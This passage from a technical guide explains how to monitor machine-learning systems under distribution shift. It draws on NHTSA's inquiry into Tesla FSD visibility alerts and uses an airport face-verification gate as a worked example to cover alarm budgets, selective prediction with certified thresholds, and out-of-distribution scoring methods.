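The three seconds is the least certain number in this budget, because it depends on what the driver is doing, which depends partly on what the driver believes about the car. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When asked whether drivers could text while using one version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding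 traffic, yes".

Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision. But NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, raised a related concern about statements that updates would reduce the need for driver attention and lead to fewer "nags". If a distracted driver takes six seconds instead of three, the car travels another 90 metres, far more than improving a one-second monitor could recover. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on reaction times. Until such figures are available, a designer should plan for a slow driver rather than an average one.

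### Count misses as well as false alarms

NHTSA asks for the number of true positives (poor visibility that the monitor detected), false negatives (poor visibility that it missed), false positives (alarms in good visibility) and true negatives (no alarm in good visibility) for each version of the monitor. The agency also asks for the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm, and the date of and reason for every adjustment.

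A made-up example shows why all four are necessary. Visibility is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and a developer raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility, alarm (true positives) | 90 | 60 |
| Poor visibility, no alarm (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Good visibility, alarm (false positives) | 99 | 10 |
| Good visibility, no alarm (true negatives) | 9,801 | 9,890 |
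| Share of minutes classified correctly | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The developer could truthfully announce that false alarms had fallen by 90% and overall accuracy had improved, even though the monitor would miss four times as much poor visibility as before. NHTSA asks Tesla to report this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause.

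The pressure to make such changes is real. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed suddenly with nothing in front of them. The agency counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, about one for every 27. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows. Some of the data were consistent with a link to the 2021 switch from radar to cameras. NHTSA found no collisions and judged the hazard low, and reports had fallen to three in the first half of 2026.

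Phantom braking comes from falsely detecting an obstacle, but a car that slowed for fog that wasn't there would feel much the same to its driver. The gentle braking in the time budget above reduces speed by 13 mph in three seconds, well within the range that drivers complained about. Tesla released updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. No public evidence shows whether its efforts to reduce false detections also made FSD slower to react in fog or glare.

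A team that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will tend to make it less sensitive. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints from owners about phantom braking but lists none for its visibility investigation, which covers more than four times as many cars. Sudden braking is obvious, but a driver who gets through fog without an alert will usually never know there should have been one. The team therefore needs a separate count of misses, and a limit on them, before it starts adjusting.

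The false alarm limit should be stated in terms a user would recognise, such as false alarms per hour of driving. A monitor that checks once a second, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 checks, would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. To keep them to one per 100 hours of driving in good visibility, the rate has to be 1 in 360,000 checks. Even then, a million cars that each drove for an hour a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. For a given monitor, a lower false alarm rate usually means a longer detection delay, and how much longer depends on the statistical test.

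### Make sure the alert reaches someone

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. Tesla's reasons are not public.

There is a reasonable case for a quieter alert, because drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds every time the sun is low and nothing happens, even when it matters. But a silent yellow message reaches only a driver who looks at the screen, and the driver who most needs the warning may be looking at a phone, or trusting the car and not paying attention. If the missing chime delays the response by two seconds, the car travels another 60 metres at motorway speed.

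A designer can use different alerts for different conditions. A silent yellow message would suit worsening visibility while the car can still stop within the visible distance, and a red message with a chime would suit the point at which it no longer can. The chime would then be rare but still sound when it is needed. The monitor would have to estimate how bad conditions are, and someone would have to test whether drivers respond to the two alerts as intended.

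NHTSA also asks whether drivers can dismiss an alert, for example by swiping it away, and it counts alerts in three groups: visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". An alert in the last group might help an engineer months later, but it doesn't warn the driver. A developer who reports that the monitor "detected" 90% of fog should therefore also report how often the driver received an alert and how long before the danger it came.

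In its first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA had already asked for that interval, the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. The letter covered crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and the 2026 letter shortened this window to 15 seconds. A crash 20 seconds after FSD handed over control would count under the first definition but not the second. An operator should set such a window before collecting data and not change it, because shortening it can lower the failure count without any improvement in the system.

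### A template for the requirements

The same four decisions apply to any monitor. The illustrative figures below are for the car in fog and for an airport gate that handles 1,000 genuine travellers an hour.

| Decision | Car in fog | Face recognition gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error | Misses at most 1 in 10,000 stopped vehicles within its stopping distance | Wrongly rejects at most 1% of genuine travellers |
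| Maximum detection delay | 1 second, at a speed that leaves room for the driver to respond and brake | 340 travellers if wrongful rejections jump to 30%, minus those who arrive while staff respond |
| False alarm budget | One per 100 hours of driving in good visibility | One a month |
| Who is told | The driver, by screen and sound, and the engineers through a log | The duty supervisor, who can open more desks, and the vendor |

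Deciding how much error to tolerate comes first, because that limit determines which shifts are harmful and therefore which alarms are false. The person who receives the alarm must have the authority and enough time to act on it.

The operator can derive the maximum delay from the amount of harm it is willing to accept before anyone acts:

maximum delay, in inputs = acceptable number of extra errors ÷ (new error rate − normal error rate)

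Suppose the gate normally rejects 0.3% of genuine travellers and the staffed desk can absorb 100 extra people before some of them miss flights. If masks raise the rate to 5%, the desk will reach that limit after about 2,100 travellers, or just over two hours. If they raise it to 30%, the desk will reach it after about 340 travellers, or 20 minutes. Both detection and the staff's response have to fit within that time. If staff need half an hour to open more desks, even an instant alarm would come too late at the 30% rate. Like the car that enters fog at full speed, the gate would need a precaution already in place, such as spare staff on duty.

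## Let the model decline single inputs

If false rejections jump to 30%, the gate in the last example has about 20 minutes before its desk overflows. Without waiting for an alarm, the model can decline the inputs it is likely to get wrong, which is called selective prediction. It attaches a confidence score to each answer and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. A gate that declines a photo can ask the traveller to lower the mask and try again, or send them to the desk without treating them as a suspected impostor.

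### When declining is worth the cost

Chi-Keung Chow, who had worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the model's best answer to input x has a probability p(x) of being right, answering costs 1 − p(x) on average. Chow's rule is therefore to decline when

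1 − p(x) > c.

If declining is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so the model should never decline if declining is at least half as bad as an error.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to decline when answering has a higher expected loss than declining. Suppose the loss is 100 for admitting an impostor, 1 for turning away a genuine traveller and 0.2 for declining. If p is the probability that both photos show the same person, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) for admitting the traveller and p for rejecting them. The gate should admit above p = 0.998, reject below p = 0.2 and decline in between.

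Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the model declines at each threshold. If lowering c from 10% to 9% makes the model decline another 1% of inputs, those inputs had a 9–10% chance of error, so declining them removes errors on about 0.1% of all inputs. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without using any correct answers, provided that the probabilities are right.

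That condition matters for masks because a real model only has estimates of p(x), which it learned from bare faces. If it had the true p(x) for every input, including masked ones, it could keep using Chow's rule unchanged after a covariate shift. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on satellite-type images, but someone still has to choose those thresholds from data.

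### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Costs can be hard to name. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of pricing the disengagement of an autopilot. An operator can instead choose a tolerable error rate and answer as many inputs as possible within it. Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

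coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of ℓ(x) × g(x) ÷ coverage

Coverage is the number of answers divided by the number of inputs, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 inputs and gets 9 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 1%.

Each threshold gives one risk value and one coverage value, and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured this curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model reported its own confidence with each answer.

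| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The error rate in the last row is very uncertain because it comes from one error in 52 answers. In the other rows, declining about a third of the inputs cut the error rate by more than half, which is a useful trade.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with that of a perfect ranking, which would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If the model is right on a share *a* of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to *a*, and *a* ÷ coverage beyond that. A model that is right on 90% of inputs could thus answer 90% of them without an error, but at 95% coverage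 its accuracy would be at most 94.7%.

This is why better-calibrated confidence may not help. Any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the curve. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photos in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, the most common correction, made confidence much more accurate but hardly moved the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the scores.

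### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold from a measured curve is risky, because the curve comes from a limited sample and a point may look best partly by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this sampling error. It requires a trained model, a target error rate, a permitted chance of failure δ, and a calibration set (inputs with known answers that the model did not train on).

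1. Sort the calibration inputs by confidence and try the middle one's confidence as the threshold.
2. Count the answers m and the errors k among the inputs that reach the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which raises coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range until the search ends.

The bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be just unlikely enough to rule out. It is the value of b that solves

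Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. With no errors this reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ, so 300 answers without an error give a bound of about 1% at δ = 5%. Each extra threshold is another chance to be lucky, so the procedure divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with a network that was right on 93.5% of them. They used about 5,000 photos for calibration and set δ to 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the model answered 78.6% of the test photos and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

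The thresholds worked, but the published guarantee looks too strong. At the 1% target, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,900 calibration photos, with about 31 errors. For those counts, with δ divided among 13 thresholds, the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the published 0.99%. A buyer who receives a certified threshold should ask for the counts and redo this calculation.

With a small calibration set, a model may have to decline more inputs to guarantee a given error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) also used CIFAR-10, with a network that was 92.9% accurate, and tested score, threshold and calibration size at 95% confidence across all 315 combinations. With 1,000 calibration photos and a 5% error target, the model using the best score answered 84.8% of test photos, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. It could have answered more and stayed within the target, but 1,000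 photos were too few to prove that. With 250 photos, two of the five scores had no threshold that could be certified. Certifying a 5% error rate at that confidence level takes at least 171 calibration answers, even if all of them are correct.

### Where a mask breaks the guarantee

Both guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary shift. Suppose an operator calibrates a gate on 5,000 bare faces in January, and in April the model answers on a masked face with confidence above the threshold. The operator cannot use the January errors to estimate how often such an answer is wrong, because none of the January photos showed a mask. A larger sample of bare faces would not help either, because the small δ accounts only for bad luck in drawing the January sample.

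In face verification, a gate that can decline uncertain inputs may still reject a genuine traveller with high confidence. A natural measure of confidence is the distance between the similarity score and the match threshold, with the gate declining scores in a band around the threshold. If a mask lowers a genuine pair's score slightly, the score lands in the band and the gate declines. If the mask lowers it a lot, the score falls below the band and the gate rejects the pair as a clear mismatch.

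The operator might see little of this, as an invented example shows. A model answers 90% of normal inputs with an error rate of 1%, and 70% of masked inputs with an error rate of 12%. Given 2,000 inputs, half of them masked, it makes 9 errors in 900 answers on normal inputs and 84 errors in 700 answers on masked ones, for a total of 93 errors in 1,600 answers.

| Share of inputs masked | Coverage | Selective risk |
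|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 88% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 85% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 70% | 12.0% |

When half the inputs are masked, coverage is only a ninth lower, but selective risk is nearly six times as high. The model declines masked inputs three times as often as normal ones, so its confidence carries some information, but far too little. If the operator had set an alarm for coverage below 85%, it would not go off until more than a quarter of the inputs were masked. By then the error rate would have more than tripled, and the operator could not see this in the log, which would show only coverage.

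### Whether confidence falls when inputs get harder

Rabanser and Papernot tested real models under growing shift. One test used CIFAR-10C, which applies computer-generated corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test photos at five levels of severity, three of which they plotted. Another used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. They published the results as curves averaged over five training runs.

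As the shift grew, the accuracy curve fell further below that of a perfect ranking. The paper concludes that declining "no longer isolates easy inputs" and that a deployed model also needs either a more robust ranking or a safeguard that detects shift. The comparison partly allows for the drop in accuracy, since a model that is right on 70% of corrupted photos could in principle answer only those and make no errors. But the gap can also grow larger when accuracy is low. If the model declined at random, the gap at low coverage would be 5 percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy and 30 points for one with 70%. The curves therefore show that declining leaves many more avoidable errors under shift, which is what an operator cares about, but they don't prove that the ranking got worse.

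Ortiz tested the effect of removing evidence, which is closer to what a mask does. The model answered the same 300 questions with 6 frames from each video instead of the usual 15–18. Its median confidence was 0.9 in both conditions. In one case, it had to work out how a brown dog kept a white dog down. It chose the right answer with confidence 1.00 when given the full set of frames, but a wrong answer with confidence 0.70 when given only 6.

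The results of this test are milder than Ortiz's conclusion that the model's confidence does not show when its answers are unreliable. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and selective risk stayed at about 9%, so declining worked as intended. At that threshold, the model would also have declined the question about the dogs, which it answered wrongly. Ortiz expected confidence to fall roughly in proportion to the number of frames, but many questions need only a few frames. Without declining, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, and average confidence fell by 2.8.

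A second experiment better supports the conclusion. Ortiz asked the model only for the letter of the answer and used the probability it assigned to that letter as its confidence. In two further conditions, Ortiz removed half of each video.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, up to 18 | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, from the whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, from the first half | 77.3% | 86.1% |
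| 6, from the second half | 78.7% | 87.2% |

When the model was given only the first half, its accuracy fell by 5.1 points and its confidence by 1.0. With 300 questions, a difference of this size is suggestive but not certain. It still fits the concern about masks, because the model lost evidence that mattered for some questions and its confidence hardly changed.

Declining low-confidence inputs sometimes works well. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to decline, on eight handwritten lowercase letters, then tested it on an equal mix of lowercase letters and capitals. It declined 21% of ordinary lowercase letters and 46% of the mix, which implies about 71% of the capitals, and only 0.81% of its answers were wrong. They also built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of letters that a classifier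 had misread. SelectiveNet declined only 24% of this set and got the copies wrong. An operator can't tell in advance which of these tests the next shift will resemble.

Calibrating on some shifted data helps. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a message. They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate on ordinary data plus two other datasets that stood in for future shifts. On new shifts, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3–5 of 27 tests when the threshold was set on a learned score combining several signs of uncertainty, and in 5–15 when it was set on the model's highest probability and certified the same way. The certificate allows a 10% chance of failure even without a shift, so about three failures in 27 would be unsurprising. They say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration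 data do not represent, which is a good reason to include masked photos in a gate's calibration set before they are needed.

### Certificates that allow for a known kind of shift

A stronger approach is to make the guarantee account for the shift. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants at most a share α of answers to be wrong and at least a share β of new inputs to be answered. The second condition matters because a model can meet the first by declining almost every input. Their method either certifies a threshold that meets both conditions or reports that it cannot.

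The method needs old inputs with known answers and new inputs without them. It assumes covariate shift and that w(x), the density ratio of new to old inputs, never exceeds a known limit B, so there must be old data wherever new inputs can fall. The operator divides the inputs into groups in advance, such as masked and bare faces at each level of confidence, and assumes that w(x) is constant within each group. The method estimates w for each group by comparing the group's share of new inputs with its share of old ones.

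It then tests each threshold on a list the operator fixed beforehand. To check the error rate, it scores every old input the model would answer, giving 1 − α for a wrong answer and −α for a right one, then multiplies each score by w(x) and averages the results. An average of zero or less means that the error rate on the new inputs is at most α. For example, with α = 5%, five errors in 100 equally weighted answers give 5 × 0.95 − 95 × 0.05 = 0. Because the weights are estimated, the method requires the upper confidence bound on this average to be below zero by a margin that covers errors in them. To check coverage, it counts how many new inputs reach the threshold, which doesn't require knowing their correct answers.

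The method is very conservative when it has to estimate the weights. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with the true weights but in only 8 with estimated ones. It had no violations in either case. A simpler method that used estimated weights without a safety margin failed the validity test in 662 settings. On real data, with a system calibrated on one set of reading questions (SQuAD) and moved to questions about news articles (NewsQA), the method certified nothing. Halving the gap between the required coverage and the maximum achievable also takes about four times as much data.

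For masks in 2020, the method would almost certainly have returned a refusal. Even with just two groups, masked and bare, and a 5% allowance for errors in the weights, it needs about 40 old masked photos to estimate the weights. If one old photo in 10,000 shows a mask, that requires about 400,000 old photos with known answers. A refusal is still useful because it shows the operator that the old test results don't support the promised error rate, but following it reduces automatic coverage to zero.

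*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found a similar drawback in engineering. It compared 12 methods that predict a range for a quantity such as the strength of concrete, where the range is meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under hard shift, such as concrete older than any in the training data, the ranges of the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value only 40–75% of the time on average. The twelfth method reweights its calibration data and declines when too little of it is relevant. The ranges it gave contained the true value close to 95% of the time overall, but it declined 85% of the points. On the concrete data, it answered only a few points, and its ranges for those contained the true value only 67% of the time. Giving it the exact weights did not make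 it decline less, because there was still too little relevant calibration data.

### Declining under any shift at all

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the limit on the density ratio. They assume that the rule for correct answers stays the same and belongs to a known class. The new inputs can come from anywhere, and an opponent may even choose them. The learner must see a batch of them, without answers, before it decides which to decline. Seeing them together lets it catch the repeated misread letters, since each copy looks normal by itself and only the cluster is suspicious.

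The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h on the old data. It then searches the class of rules for one that gets every old input right but disagrees with h on many of the new ones, and declines the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new batch, counting only inputs it still answers. The remaining answers can then be wrong on at most a share ε of the batch, because the true rule also fits all the old data, and if h made more errors than that, the search would have found the true rule and continued. Each round declines more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

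Declining inputs can reduce coverage to zero, as in the example of the square cut into quarters from the discussion of density ratios. The two rules that fit its training data give different labels to every new point, so Rejectron would correctly decline all of them.

The share of new inputs that the model declines is at most the share of old inputs it declines plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. That distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, in which case the model could decline every new input. If half of all travellers wear masks and almost no old photo shows one, the distance is about 0.5, so the gate might decline every masked face and send 500 people an hour to the desk. The error guarantee is also weak when the model declines most inputs, because it limits errors as a share of all new inputs rather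 than of the inputs the model answers. If errors may reach 2% of inputs and the model answers only 10% of them, a fifth of its answers could be wrong.

It also takes a lot of data. With n old and n new inputs, the theorem keeps errors on new inputs below 2ε and declined old inputs below ε, where

ε = √(8d × ln(2n) ÷ n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) ÷ n.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 (a very simple class), a million inputs of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.4%, so up to 6.8% of new inputs could get a wrong answer. A gate that handles 1,000 travellers an hour would need about 42 days of non-stop operation to collect a million new photos, about as long as masks took to become common in the United States. Neural networks have far larger values of d, so the formula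 gives no useful limit for them.

In the experiment with letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler version. They trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and declined any it marked as clearly new. With a suitable cut-off, this gave a low error rate on the mix of lowercase and capitals while declining few ordinary lowercase letters. They warn against using the approach to make up for training data that leave people out, for example in software that classifies gender from faces, because the model may then decline mostly inputs from one group. They recommend collecting more varied data instead, even if it costs more. Masks raise the same problem because some age groups wore them more than others.

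Goel and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of actions, such as driving. Their learner has recordings of an expert's actions in the old conditions. For the new conditions, it has only a record of the situations the same expert encountered, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. The learner follows one policy that fits the old recordings, checks it against a small set of others that fit them equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. The guarantee limits how often the car stops in the old conditions and how much worse than the expert it drives in the new ones. But it covers only the driving before the stop, so it leaves out what can happen to a car stopped in a live lane.

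## Score how unfamiliar each input is

Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs a batch of new inputs before it can decline any, but a gate may have to make that decision for the first masked face it scans. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts this by scoring how much a single input differs from the training data, usually with numbers the model already computes.

### Four common scores

Suppose a network sorts road images into cars, lorries and cyclists. It turns each image x into a list of features, f(x), and then computes from them one raw score per class, called a logit, z. Two common OOD scores use the logits, and two use the features.

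The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence in its top answer. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

max over classes k of exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy uses the same sum without the division, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input:

E(x) = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, whereas energy also depends on how large they are.

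The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from f(x) to the features of the k-th closest training image.

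In a made-up example, the network produces logits of 6, 2 and 1 for a clear image of a car, and 2, −2 and −3 for a foggy one. The clear image has the features (5, 1) and the foggy one (4, 2). The features of cars in the training data average (4, 1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and the two features are uncorrelated. The stored training images have the features (5, 1.1), (4.2, 0.9) and (3.5, 1), and k is 1.

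| Score | Clear image | Foggy image | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 | Logits |
| Energy | −6.02 | −2.02 | Logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 25 | Features, class averages, covariance matrix |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.10 | 1.12 | Features of the input and of stored training images |

Fog lowered all three logits by 4, so the gaps between them stayed the same and the softmax output did not change. Both images lie at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the average car, but fog changed the feature that rarely varies, so the Mahalanobis distance rose to 25. Real shifts are less tidy, and no score is best for all of them.

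Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods in the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that softmax adds almost no computing time, whereas nearest-neighbour search can take orders of magnitude longer. They also warn that methods which rely on stored training features are vulnerable to privacy attacks, a serious drawback at a gate, where the features are the templates of real people's faces. A gate would probably still have to use one of the two distances, because a face verification algorithm compares two templates instead of choosing between classes. The vendor would then have to give the operator access to the templates.

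In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that computers round very high softmax confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95. An engineer should fix this rounding problem before trying a more elaborate score.

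### Setting the threshold

The operator usually has no examples of the next shift, so they have to set the threshold using normal inputs. With 10,000 normal inputs, the operator can sort the scores and set the threshold so that the 100 most unusual inputs exceed it. This flags about 1% of normal inputs, or about ten travellers an hour at a gate that handles 1,000 an hour. The procedure is similar to choosing the confidence threshold below which a system declines to answer, except that the inputs don't need to be labelled with correct answers.

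Setting the threshold using only normal images fixes the rate of false flags but leaves the rate of misses unknown. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images on average.

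### New classes and changed appearance

OOD research usually concerns inputs that belong to none of the classes a model knows, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. By convention, inputs from known classes that differ in lighting, style or quality count as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle them (*COOkeD*, 2025).

A mask changes only a known person's appearance, so a detector that followed this convention perfectly would give masked and bare faces the same scores and have an AUROC of 0.5 at detecting masks.

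Zhang and colleagues measured how far real detectors are from this ideal. Their standard test required detectors to separate photos of new classes from ordinary ImageNet photos. Their "full-spectrum" test also required detectors to treat three other sets of images of known classes as normal: photos with blur, noise or other corruptions (ImageNet-C), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and newly collected photos (ImageNet-V2). When the new classes resembled the known ones, the AUROC of most methods was more than 0.10 lower on the full-spectrum test. Softmax dropped from 0.76 to 0.61, while MOS, which fell least, dropped from 0.73 to 0.66.

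Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. For an operator it is partly good news, because the scores do react to changed appearance. The classifier also got far more of the altered photos wrong, with accuracy of 76% on the ordinary photos and 54% on the full-spectrum mix, so many of the flags that the benchmark penalises would have been useful warnings. An operator who buys the detector with the best full-spectrum result might get the one least likely to react to masks.

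Jaeger and colleagues object to the usual tests for this reason. Most OOD papers say they aim to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether the detector finds outliers, whether or not the classifier got them right. Jaeger and colleagues instead used each score to choose which answers to keep, and measured the error rate among those answers, averaged over all levels of coverage.

No published method beat plain softmax confidence across realistic shifts. For a vision transformer, a widely used type of network, this average error on tissue images from other hospitals was 6.3% with softmax and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis did better, at 22.2% against 25.5% for softmax, when the new inputs were photos of unknown classes from a very different dataset. OOD scores did better mainly on such distant new classes. A buyer should therefore ask how well a detector finds the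 model's errors on inputs like the operator's own, and treat an AUROC for new classes as weak evidence of this.

### How well the scores notice changed appearance

In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) used a vision transformer to test how well 14 OOD scores separate ordinary ImageNet photos from altered photos of the same classes. The four scores above had these AUROCs:

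| Score | Newly collected photos | AI-generated photos | Corrupted photos | Paintings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The scores barely beat guessing on subtle changes and do moderately well on obvious ones. A mask is obvious to a person, but none of these datasets contains masked faces, so the table doesn't show how well the scores would detect them. The two distances look like the better choices for a large change in appearance, and softmax looks like the worst.

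The layer the features come from also matters. Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers of the network, roughly the third to the seventh of twelve, best separated altered photos from ordinary ones. They attribute this to early layers recording colours and edges that most photos share, and the last layers keeping mainly information about the class. A gate operator using a vendor's finished software usually can't read the middle layers, although the model's developer can.

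Large pretrained models do not remove the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, spotted new classes better than a network of similar size trained only on ImageNet. But in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were much worse than CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, at telling AI-generated images from real ones. The paper suggests that DINO's training makes it less sensitive to small local changes, which would include the traces that image generators leave.

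A shift that affects every input can also make a detector less effective in its other uses. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested how well scores find new classes when all the images, familiar and new, are heavily corrupted. With a small vision transformer, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57 and the energy score's fell from 0.85 to 0.61. Similarly, if a gate uses an OOD score to catch fakes, the fakes might no longer stand out once everyone wears a mask.

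The choice of detector also depends on the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 models and attributed over 20% of the variation in performance to the particular pairing of model and detector. A detector that works well on one model may therefore not work well on another, so operators should test it again after every software update. Car software must also locate objects as well as classify them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers aircraft that land using cameras, notes that most detectors were designed for classifying images and very few for detecting objects.

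### Why the scores miss things

Li and colleagues argue that such failures come from the approach itself, and that a better formula will not fix them. A classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

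A masked face could fail in the same way. If the mask moves a traveller's template among those of other people's bare faces, every distance looks normal, but the comparison with the traveller's own reference photo fails. The algorithm idemia-005, which gave most masked travellers a low score, may have behaved like this, although NIST did not examine the templates.

Even when some features reflect the change, a distance can miss it because hundreds of irrelevant features also contribute. Li and colleagues chose the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from OOD ones, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose the combinations, and the best combinations for one set of images made the score worse on others.

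Scores based on confidence don't distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from unfamiliarity with the input. An ordinary photo of a desk and a keyboard lowers the classifier's confidence because two labels are correct. The classifier gave striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, about as much confidence as normal photos, so the scores could not separate the two.

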